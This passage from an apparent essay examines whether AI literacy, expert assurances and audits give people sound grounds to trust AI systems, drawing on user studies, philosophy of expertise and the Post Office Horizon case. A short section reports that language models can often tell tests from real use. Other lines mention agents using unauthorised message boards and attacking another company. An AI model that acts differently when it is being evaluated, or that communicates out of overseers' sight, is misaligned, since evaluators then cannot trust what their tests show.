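If the course only makes her trust the system less, her over-reliance falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but she now rejects a quarter of the right advice and makes more mistakes than before. A researcher who looked only at wrong advice would still call this a success. If her trust becomes more accurate instead, she accepts 80 pieces of advice, down from 84. A questionnaire about how much she trusts the system might then show almost no change, although she has become much better at using it.

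Many studies don't record which advice people accept, so they don't measure calibrated trust. Some measure how willing people are to use AI, and others compare how well people think they did with how well they actually did.

### Specialists and explanations

In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools, then surveyed 197 more. The tools, which were made for data scientists, drew charts of how much each fact contributed to a model's predictions. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. The study had no comparison group from outside the profession, so it cannot show that data scientists are worse at this than anyone else.

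Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI in a study first released in 2021. Participants watched robots that accounted for their actions in different ways. One gave reasons in ordinary language, and another displayed the numbers it used to rank its possible actions, without explanation. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. People without a background in AI tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. Those with a background in AI thought the numbers might be useful for finding faults, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant. The groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI, because one consisted of students on AI courses and the other of workers from an online platform.

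Technical people can also judge a system poorly because they know little about its subject. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) asked 116 people to review 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. Each photograph had a label, supposedly from an image classifier, and highlighting on the parts of the animal that supported the label. Only 19 of the labels were right. Some participants had studied entomology for at least a year. The others knew little or nothing about it, and most of them were computing students.

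After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the classifier. The novices' trust stayed high whether they saw all the right labels first or all the wrong ones, and at the end they overestimated how often the classifier had been right. The entomologists noticed the errors. Those who saw the right labels first lost trust as the wrong ones appeared, while those who saw the wrong labels first mostly kept distrusting the classifier even after it stopped making mistakes. One of them wrote that its early misidentifications "were too scandalous".

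The study included no novices from outside computing, so a computing education may have helped a little. It was plainly not enough, because nobody can spot a mislabeled butterfly without knowing something about butterflies. The entomologists' trust depended too much on first impressions, but low trust was reasonable for a classifier that was wrong more than half the time.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

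A newer experiment tested whether experienced programmers know when AI helps them with their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR. On average, each had worked for five years on the software project they would be contributing to. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin toss decided for nearly every task whether they were allowed to use AI. The researchers then estimated the effect of AI on the time a task took:

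$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. The researchers adjusted their estimate of $S$ to account for how long the developers had expected each task to take, in case the coin flips had put harder tasks in one group. They also asked several groups of people what they thought the effect was.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
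|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, forecast | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measurement | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

The machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and universities, knew the design of the study, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They still did no better than the economists, and worse than the developers. But they were all forecasting the same number, so this was one large mistake that many people shared, which is weak evidence of how often specialists are wrong.

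The developers could also choose not to use AI when it was allowed. In a sample of screen recordings, they used it on about 84 per cent of the tasks where they had that choice, so they seem to have often relied on it when it slowed them down. This was not always an error of judgement. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which may be worth a few extra minutes. Others said they had used it more than usual because of the experiment, although it slowed them down about as much as it did the other developers.

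The same developers were fairly good at telling which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. One likely explanation is that they get feedback on how long tasks take, but not on how AI changes that time, because they do each task only once, either with AI or without it.

The measured slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 39 per cent, and comes from an unusual setting. The projects had more than a million lines of code on average, the developers knew them very well, and the AI tools date from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down programmers in general.

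Later results support that warning. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put some people off.

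If the figure for the ten returning developers is about right, their old belief that AI saved them 20 per cent of their time has come true because the tools improved, not because the developers became better judges of them. The first trial is out of date as a measure of whether AI helps programmers, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and be wrong about whether it helps.

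### What goes with knowing more about AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four polls in which between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted this. It also reports that all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

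The researchers then found the reverse in a series of studies. In a comparison of 27 countries, those with less AI expertise were more receptive to AI. In another study, undergraduates who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for their assignments. The studies of individuals used tests of 17 or 25 questions about AI, so they measured what people knew rather than what they thought they knew.

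Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who knows little about AI may be impressed by a program that predicts which jokes people will find funny, thinking it must have a sense of humour, while someone who knows more sees pattern matching. In their last study, they varied how much the tasks seemed to need human qualities. When the tasks did not seem to need any, the result reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more receptive.

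This counts against the first premise of the competence proposal, that people distrust good AI because they know too little about it. For tasks that seem human, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. But the studies measured willingness to use AI, and they don't show whose willingness was more justified. Students may rely on a chatbot too much by handing it their essays, or too little by refusing to let it check their spelling.

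Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, come closer to measuring accuracy. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, participants got 13 right, about three more than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. Even the highest-scoring quarter overestimated their scores.

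Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. This result has attracted attention for suggesting that AI literacy makes people worse at using AI, though it is weak evidence for that claim. The AI literacy questionnaire asks people to rate their own abilities, and someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may well overrate her logic too. Tully and colleagues wrote their tests partly to avoid this problem. A person can also misjudge her total score and still be good at noticing which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

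Another possible reason for the high estimates is that participants were rating ChatGPT rather than themselves. They had expected it to solve 16.5 of the problems on its own, almost exactly the score they later gave themselves.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a further experiment with 452 participants. The researchers promised participants extra pay for judging their performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical, and is "not really helping people actually interact fruitfully with AI systems". He may be right, but his data would look the same if literacy had no effect and confident people described themselves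 as literate.

People who misjudge their own ability can also trust AI too little. Koch describes a study of 249 people by Gaole He and colleagues, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In another study, by Shuai Ma and colleagues, people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more sensibly. If these findings hold for lending, a loan officer may need to learn how well she judges loans as much as how the scoring system works.

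### What training does

Neither Tully's group nor Fernandes's taught anyone about AI. People who know more about AI may also be younger, better educated or more interested in technology, and any of these could affect how they use it. In one study, Tully and colleagues found that AI literacy predicted how much people used AI even after allowing for their general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology. This removes some alternative explanations, but only an experiment that assigns training at random can show what training does.

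In a 2022 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave some people a short tutorial on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help, and gave others no tutorial. After the tutorial, people who were already good at the task relied less on the model for cases unlike those it had learned from, where it tended to be wrong. The tutorial made no difference to people who were bad at the task.

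This experiment is the best evidence for the modest claim, because it measured reliance and compared people with and without training. The result also fits the study of insect labels. People can learn from a tutorial that models fail on unfamiliar cases, but not what the right answer is in those cases. A loan officer who has learned that the scoring system is unreliable for farmers still has to be able to read a farmer's accounts.

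Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe Chiang and Yin's result more broadly, as showing that literacy makes users more discerning. They also cite a study in which digital literacy was associated with more trust in medical AI, and AI literacy with less. The study calls this lower trust informed scepticism. It may be an improvement, but only if trust falls more for wrong outputs than for right ones.

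Haritz and colleagues argue from such findings that schools should explicitly aim to teach calibrated trust. In their method, pupils meet the same idea in several forms. To learn how a classifier works, for example, they might sort cards with pictures of animals, then draw the sorting rules as a tree of yes-or-no questions, and finally write the rules in code. Pupils first use a ready-made version, then change it, and then make their own. At each stage they have to explain why the system gives its results.

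The case for this rests partly on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Haritz and colleagues think that pupils who can change a system will similarly learn to put its errors in context. But people who are more willing to use an algorithm don't necessarily trust it more accurately. Their willingness improves decisions when the algorithm is better than they are, and makes them worse when it isn't.

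Current lessons rarely follow these recommendations. In a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, 89 dealt with learning from labelled examples, and in 69 of those, pupils only used a system that someone else had made. In another review, of 133 activities, only about 3 per cent looked at the same algorithm from both a technical and a social point of view. A pupil who sees only an unfair result, or only the mechanism behind it, will find it hard to connect the two.

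Haritz and colleagues hope that pupils will learn to see an AI system's errors as predictable consequences of design choices and limits in the data. A pupil could do this with a tree of questions that fits on a whiteboard, but OpenAI's own staff needed months to find out why their models kept mentioning goblins. Better lessons would not remove this difficulty. The pupil might learn something useful, such as that systems do worse on cases unlike their training data, or she might wrongly conclude that all AI systems are as easy to follow as the one she studied. Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method improves trust.

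Haritz and colleagues also report that, in the wider literature, novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very frequent users may rely on it too much. This is hard to reconcile with Tully's results, in which the people who knew least were generally the most receptive. Distinguishing familiarity from knowledge could resolve the conflict, since someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how it fails. Haritz and colleagues suggest this too, and it would explain why they want deeper lessons rather than more practice.

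A trial with doctors shows how much can still go wrong after training. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

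The physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 21. These scores cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

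The trial shows that trained physicians score lower when AI advice is faulty, but it doesn't show that their training was useless. All 44 had received it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may also have come from the benefit of sound advice rather than the harm of faulty advice. Separating these effects would require both trained and untrained physicians, each divided into groups that receive sound advice, faulty advice or none. Splitting 44 people among those six groups would leave only seven or eight in each, so the trial would have to be much larger.

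Changes to a system can also improve how people rely on it, without their taking a course. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. When answers came with an explanation, people accepted both right and wrong ones more often, like the loan officer who simply trusts the system more. When answers came with links to sources, people accepted right ones more often and wrong ones less often. An explanation that contradicted itself also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

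Encouraging people to reflect seems to have a more limited effect. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 participants, some of whom received feedback meant to make them think about their own thinking. The feedback led them to leave less to an AI assistant, which may matter for keeping their skills, but it did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by between half a question and one question out of six, so people who work with AI do not always overrate themselves.

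Training people to operate an AI tool doesn't necessarily teach them to judge how much it helps. Becker and colleagues gave developers live lessons in a code editor with AI features, and checked that they could use it to change files and undo the changes. The developers still misjudged whether AI saved them time, and they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the editor. Chiang and Yin's tutorials reduced over-reliance in unfamiliar cases, but only among people who could already do the task well. No trial has yet shown that a course in AI enables people to recognise wrong advice on a subject they don't understand. The physicians in Qazi's study accepted some wrong advice even on a subject they knew.

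## Can the public rely on specialists' assurances instead?

Passengers can be right to board an aircraft without knowing how it works, even though no single engineer could explain every part of it. They depend in much the same way on medicines and on colleagues, whose brains nobody can read. If this dependence is justified, the limits of specialists' explanations might not matter much for AI. The loan officer could trust someone who has examined the scoring system, as passengers trust the people who certified the aircraft.

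### Depending on what other people know

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this kind of dependence is rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, although he had no evidence of his own, only good reasons to think that other people had it. In general, he argued, a person can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it, even if they could not follow those reasons themselves.

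Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. No one person had all the evidence for the result, so if knowing it required having all that evidence, nobody knew it.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on her illness should still not diagnose herself, because her judgement will be worse than a doctor's. This goes against the competence proposal, but Hardwig adds two conditions on deferring to experts that matter for AI. A chain of people who take each other's word has to end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson can also reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter, is lying, or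 is covering for colleagues.

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that experts depend on each other but rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. This makes little difference to the loan officer, because a specialist's assurance is no stronger than the specialist's own grounds for it, whether or not it counts as evidence.

### Choosing whom to believe

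Suppose a bank wants to buy a scoring system. The company selling it says the system is sound, and a university researcher says it isn't. The bank's manager could try to settle the question herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising, since the specialists have much more training. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looked instead at evidence about the specialists themselves, including their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of them, their interests and their track records.

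The manager may not understand the arguments, but she can notice if the researcher answers every point the company makes and the company answers none of his. Goldman admits that this evidence can mislead, because a practised debater can seem better informed than he is.

She could also count how many specialists are on each side. Goldman shows with a short calculation that extra voices sometimes add nothing. Let $H$ be the claim that the system is sound, and let $X$ and $Y$ be two evaluators' reports that it is. Together, the reports change the odds of $H$ by a factor of

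$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

The fraction on the left is the weight of $X$ alone, and the fraction on the right is what $Y$ adds. If the second evaluator just repeats the first, he is as likely to agree when the system is faulty as when it is sound, so the fraction on the right is 1.

Suppose that half of all such systems are sound, and that each evaluator approves 90 per cent of sound systems and 30 per cent of faulty ones. One approval raises the probability that this system is sound from 50 to 75 per cent. A second, independent approval raises it to 90 per cent. If the second evaluator only reran the first one's tests and was bound to get the same results, the probability stays at 75 per cent.

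Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. This is partly right, because a person who repeats someone else's view may have chosen carefully whom to repeat. But two evaluators who run the same tests will still miss the same faults.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, but the gap is large enough that the manager should ask who paid for a test.

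Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens, so people can check astronomers' predictions without learning astronomy. The bank could similarly count how many of the borrowers it approved repaid their loans. But it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has no track record for the people with the most reason to ask for one.

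### What an assurance needs

A specialist's assurance gives the loan officer good reason to rely on a system if the specialist has good grounds for it, is honest about those grounds, and can be checked by someone else. A specialist who cannot explain a system still has good grounds for some assurances, but not for others.

| Assurance | Grounds it needs | Possible without explaining the system? |
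|---|---|---|
| "We trained it on 200,000 old loans." | Development records | Yes |
| "It is right about 95 in 100 salaried applicants." | Results for a fair sample of them | Yes |
| "It refused her because of her debts." | The cause of this output | No |
| "It will never penalise anyone for a higher income." | Knowledge of every possible application | Only with a proof |

Hardwig's chain fails when the applicant asks why the system refused her and nobody has found the cause. The officer may believe the bank's technical staff, who believe the developer, but none of them has any evidence about the cause. An officer who hears that the system is usually right and then tells the applicant that her debts were the reason is claiming more than anyone knows.

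Honesty is also harder to check. Hardwig thought that bias does less damage among specialists than between specialists and laypeople, because specialists can test each other's arguments. But when a company keeps its system's weights and records secret, outside specialists are effectively laypeople about that system. The researchers who investigated Volkswagen's engines were in a similar position until they found Bosch's documents.

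People trust their colleagues even though nobody can trace a colleague's decisions through her brain, which might suggest that none of this is necessary. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that people, too, often make up plausible reasons for what they have done. They think people manage to trust one another by asking questions, challenging inconsistencies and checking what would change the other person's mind, and they want users to treat AI systems the same way.

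But they acknowledge the comparison has limits. People have similar brains and lives, so they can expect others to have goals and beliefs roughly like their own. Nobody can safely expect this of a language model, which might also answer every question coherently and still be unreliable or deceptive. A colleague also has a job and a reputation to lose. Durán and Pozzi (2025) write in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that philosophers who think people can rely on machines but not trust them say machines lack an "extra factor", such as goodwill or responsibility. A specialist who vouches for the system could have this factor, because the officer can hold her responsible if she was careless.

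### Reliability without explanation

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend relying on computer simulations that nobody can follow, such as those scientists use to study the climate. A large simulation has far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so if justification required checking each one, nobody could justifiably believe its predictions.

They propose computational reliabilism instead. On this view, a person can justifiably believe a result if a reliable process produced it, and she can learn that the process is reliable without following it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such knowledge:

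- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of the method's successes and failures
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use it

Durán and Pozzi apply the idea to AI and add that researchers can debate a system's output without examining its inner workings. For example, an AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might cause more herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The researchers didn't need to examine the network's weights because they were debating the drug's effects on patients.

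Doctors relied on this kind of evidence long before AI. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that doctors should care more about a system's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain it. His examples include aspirin and lithium. Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades without being sure how it works.

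A convincing explanation can also be worse than none. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. They expected the drugs to save lives because patients with those heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. It took a trial to show that two of the drugs made death more likely. In that trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

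Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, hold that understanding how a system works builds trust more effectively than watching it or blindly relying on a proof or an expert's statement. Their evidence is a case study of a computer processor, not an experiment on trust. In their method, engineers describe what the system should do in each situation, and those descriptions are later used to explain why it did something. That might work well for a processor, but nobody can write such descriptions for most of what a language model does.

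However, the comparison with medicines also has weaknesses. A tablet made next year will contain the same drug as the tablets in the original trial, whereas a company may update its model every few months while users find new uses for it. A good record is evidence about the version and uses that produced it. People who know how the system works can sometimes tell whether that record still applies. Once doctors knew why the pneumonia system rated asthmatics as low-risk, they could see that its predictions would fail in a hospital that stopped giving those patients extra care. London could rightly reply that a system needs new tests for each new use, but such testing is expensive.

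Rare failures are also hard to detect, even in medicines. The antibiotic chloramphenicol causes an often fatal blood disorder in very roughly one patient in 30,000, so a trial with 3,000 patients would have only about a one in ten chance of including a single case. Durán and Pozzi call an algorithm reliable if it gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Taken literally, this definition would cover a system that was right 51 per cent of the time. A system that tells one cancer patient she is healthy can also count as reliable, which Durán and Pozzi recognise as a problem. They also worry that people may have only a few indicators of a system's reliability and give those too much weight.

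Some decisions need reasons however reliable the system is. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, is torn about this. He thinks people ought to trust an AI system's advice if it is consistently reliable, even if they don't understand it. But if nobody knows the reasons for the advice, anyone can easily contest it, and it may then be useless for tasks such as making policy. A patient who takes aspirin mainly wants the headache to stop, but a refused applicant wants to know whether the refusal was right. Hearing that the system is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't help her, because she may be one of the other 5 per cent.

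Durán and Pozzi give a more extreme case, a network that reportedly distinguished criminals from other people by their facial features with 95 per cent accuracy. A judge who imprisoned someone because of the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights, even if the network were more accurate.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Where a good record would be enough, the next question is how good the record has to be. Suppose that a company tests its model on 3,000 independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

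$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate that high, which would mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

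The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the company wrote 30 test cases and reworded each 100 times, and the wording made no difference to whether the model failed, it effectively ran only 30 tests. The upper bound is then nearly 10 per cent.

The tests also have to resemble actual use. Suppose 1 per cent of real applications come from a group missing from the tests, such as farmers, and the model gets half of these wrong. It would pass all 3,000 tests and then make 5,000 mistakes in a million applications.

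Testing alone can establish little when failures have to be very rare, as they do in aircraft. Regulators want the expected rate of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be below one per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, a company that relied only on tests would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, pointed out this problem for software in 1993.

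Engineers therefore also rely on what they know about the design. They work out how each part could fail and add backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time. No engineer can explain the whole aircraft, but each important part has someone who can explain it, just as somebody in Hardwig's physics team knew where each number came from. There may be nobody who can explain a given part of a large neural network. The passenger's trust rests on many people's explanations as well as on a safety record, so it is a poor model for trusting such a network.

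Language models pose a problem that aircraft don't, because they may be able to distinguish a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and had them estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human baseline.

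A model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. But if it does behave differently, the company could run three million tests and still learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere, just as regulators learned little from laboratory tests about the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road.

### The Post Office and Horizon

British courts accepted assurances about a much simpler system, with terrible results. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. When a branch had less money than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Over the next sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

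One of them was Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence about Horizon at her trial. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had found a fault that could cause errors in branch accounts, but the defence did not learn of it. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The engineer later told a public inquiry that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him.

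Sub-postmasters could do little to challenge the evidence. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the records that might have contained such evidence belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. In December 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued, a High Court judge finally found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more in 2024.

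Horizon was ordinary software, and engineers could find and describe its faults when they looked. The assurances failed because people who knew about the faults did not disclose them and nobody outside could check. With a learned system, an honest engineer might still not be able to tell the court whether a particular figure was wrong.

The case also shows why a good overall record says little about a disputed result. Suppose that 12,000 branches each submit accounts once a month, and that the software creates a serious false shortfall in only one set of accounts in 10,000. That would be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If there were also 50 real thefts a year, then

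$$\frac{14}{14 + 50} \approx 22\%$$

of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A witness could truthfully say that the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time, and a jury that relied on this could still convict an innocent person in more than one case in five.

### Evaluators inside AI companies, and audits by law

AI companies have begun to accept more outside checking. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed evaluators from other organisations, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

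Embedded evaluators could improve on short visits. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and their agreement with the company ruled out some of the most important questions. Evaluators who were there all year could watch training as it happened. An evaluator there in May might have asked why agents were using unauthorised message boards, two months before some of them attacked another company. Embedded evaluators could also collect forecasts before each update and publish how they turned out, which would give the public the kind of track record that Goldman recommends.

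But these are pledges, and a company that can choose its evaluators, limit what they see or dismiss them has considerable influence over what they report. The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. It had a system that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Embedded evaluators would at least work for someone other than the company, but they would still depend on its goodwill for access.

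Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers by law, so a developer cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. An audit's value to the public depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own safety policy will pass a company that has a vague policy and follows it. An auditor who can read internal fault reports, choose new tests and question staff could find out whether the company is hiding something, which nobody did for Misra's defence.

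Even a very good auditor can't supply grounds for trust that nobody has. She can confirm that a company ran 3,000 tests and reported them honestly, but the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. If she has access to the model's weights, she faces the same difficulty as the company's own researchers in working out what they do.

A specialist could make her assurance much more useful by stating which version she tested and for which uses, how she chose the cases, how many failures she found, what she was not allowed to see, and who paid her. If her statement covered salaried applicants but not farmers, for example, a bank could use the AI system's score for the salaried applicants and have a loan officer read the farmers' accounts.

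## Why are professionals without technical training still needed?

The division-of-labour reply claims both that not everyone can become an AI specialist and that AI specialists lack knowledge that other professions have. These claims need separate evidence because the first could be true without the second. Even if AI specialists knew everything that doctors and lawyers know, people would still have limited time to train as specialists.

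### The shortage of time

Radiologists, who diagnose illness from X-rays and other scans, show how little time professionals can have. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on observations of 40 radiologists at work in a large American hospital. Radiologists train for at least six years after medical school. Those who diagnosed breast cancer each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. At that pace, a 20-hour course in AI would take the time of at least 400 evaluations per radiologist, which a hospital could probably spare once. A three-year degree would take the time of more than 60,000. So the shortage of time rules out training every professional as an AI specialist, but not teaching them AI literacy.

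The argument from time would hold even if AI specialists were better at everything. Suppose Anna, an AI specialist, can either read 120 mammograms or audit two AI systems in a day. Ben can read 100 mammograms a day but would need ten days to audit one system. If Anna spends a day reading mammograms, the hospital loses two audits. Ben would need 20 days to replace them, in which he could have read 2,000 mammograms. Anna should therefore do the audits and Ben should read the mammograms, even though she is better at both.

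But this only shows that someone has to read the mammograms. A person who expects AI to take over that work can accept the arithmetic and still see no need for Ben. The claim about knowledge is more important, because a hospital that wants to replace Ben with a machine first has to find out whether the machine reads mammograms as well as he does, and may need a radiologist's knowledge to do so.

### Who decides what the right answer is

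Developers use the terms "labels" and "ground truth" for the correct answers attached to a system's training and test examples. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring system whose training data classify each past candidate as good or not. Somebody has to decide which candidates were good. If a company counts everyone who was later promoted as good, the system will learn to predict promotions. An AI specialist could see from the data that hardly any part-time staff were promoted, but a personnel manager might know that one director refused to promote them however well they worked.

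Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021) followed 23 managers in a hospital's radiology department for 11 months in 2019, as they considered five AI tools. Most also worked as radiologists. They first looked at each tool's published accuracy, usually given as the probability that the tool would rate a random diseased case above a random healthy one. One tool, which used a hand X-ray to judge whether a child's bones were developing normally for their age, scored 0.989 out of 1. But all five tools disappointed the managers when they tried them on the hospital's own cases, including one for outlining brain tumours that included half the scalp in its outline.

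When they looked for the reason, they began to doubt the labels. For one breast cancer tool, experts had judged the cases by looking only at the current mammogram, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the AI, which saw nothing else. In practice, radiologists always compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession considers it malpractice not to. For bone age, radiologists use several reference books and often disagree, sometimes with their own earlier readings.

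A simple calculation shows how much poor labels can distort a test. Suppose that a tool answers yes or no, that it is right in a proportion $a$ of cases, and that the labels are right in a proportion $l$. If their errors are independent, the tool agrees with the labels in a proportion

$$al + (1-a)(1-l)$$

of cases. The second term covers the cases where both are wrong, and so agree. If the labels are right 90 per cent of the time, a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time will score only 86 per cent. Another tool might have learned to copy the labellers' mistakes and agree with them in 98 per cent of cases. It would be right between 88 and 92 per cent of the time, so the test would rank the worse tool far above the better one. Labels this poor are realistic, since Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10 to 20 per cent of cases.

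AI specialists know that labels contain errors and have methods for finding some of them, but they would probably not know that radiologists never read a mammogram on its own. The managers deserve only part of the credit, however, because they had accepted the published scores until their own trials went badly. They also discovered that they had no reliable measure of their own accuracy. "I have no idea how good we are," one manager said. Although their knowledge did not give them the right answers, they knew from it what better evidence would look like, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up.

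The managers also decided how accurate each tool had to be. One tool sorted chest X-rays so that radiologists would see urgent cases first. The managers changed its labels so that an enlarged heart no longer counted as abnormal, and they didn't mind if it marked too many cases as urgent, as long as it missed no urgent ones. They continued with this tool and with the ones for bone age and brain tumours, where their existing methods were poor. They remained undecided about the two breast cancer tools. All of these tools were image classifiers at a single hospital and are now old, but newer tools need labels too.

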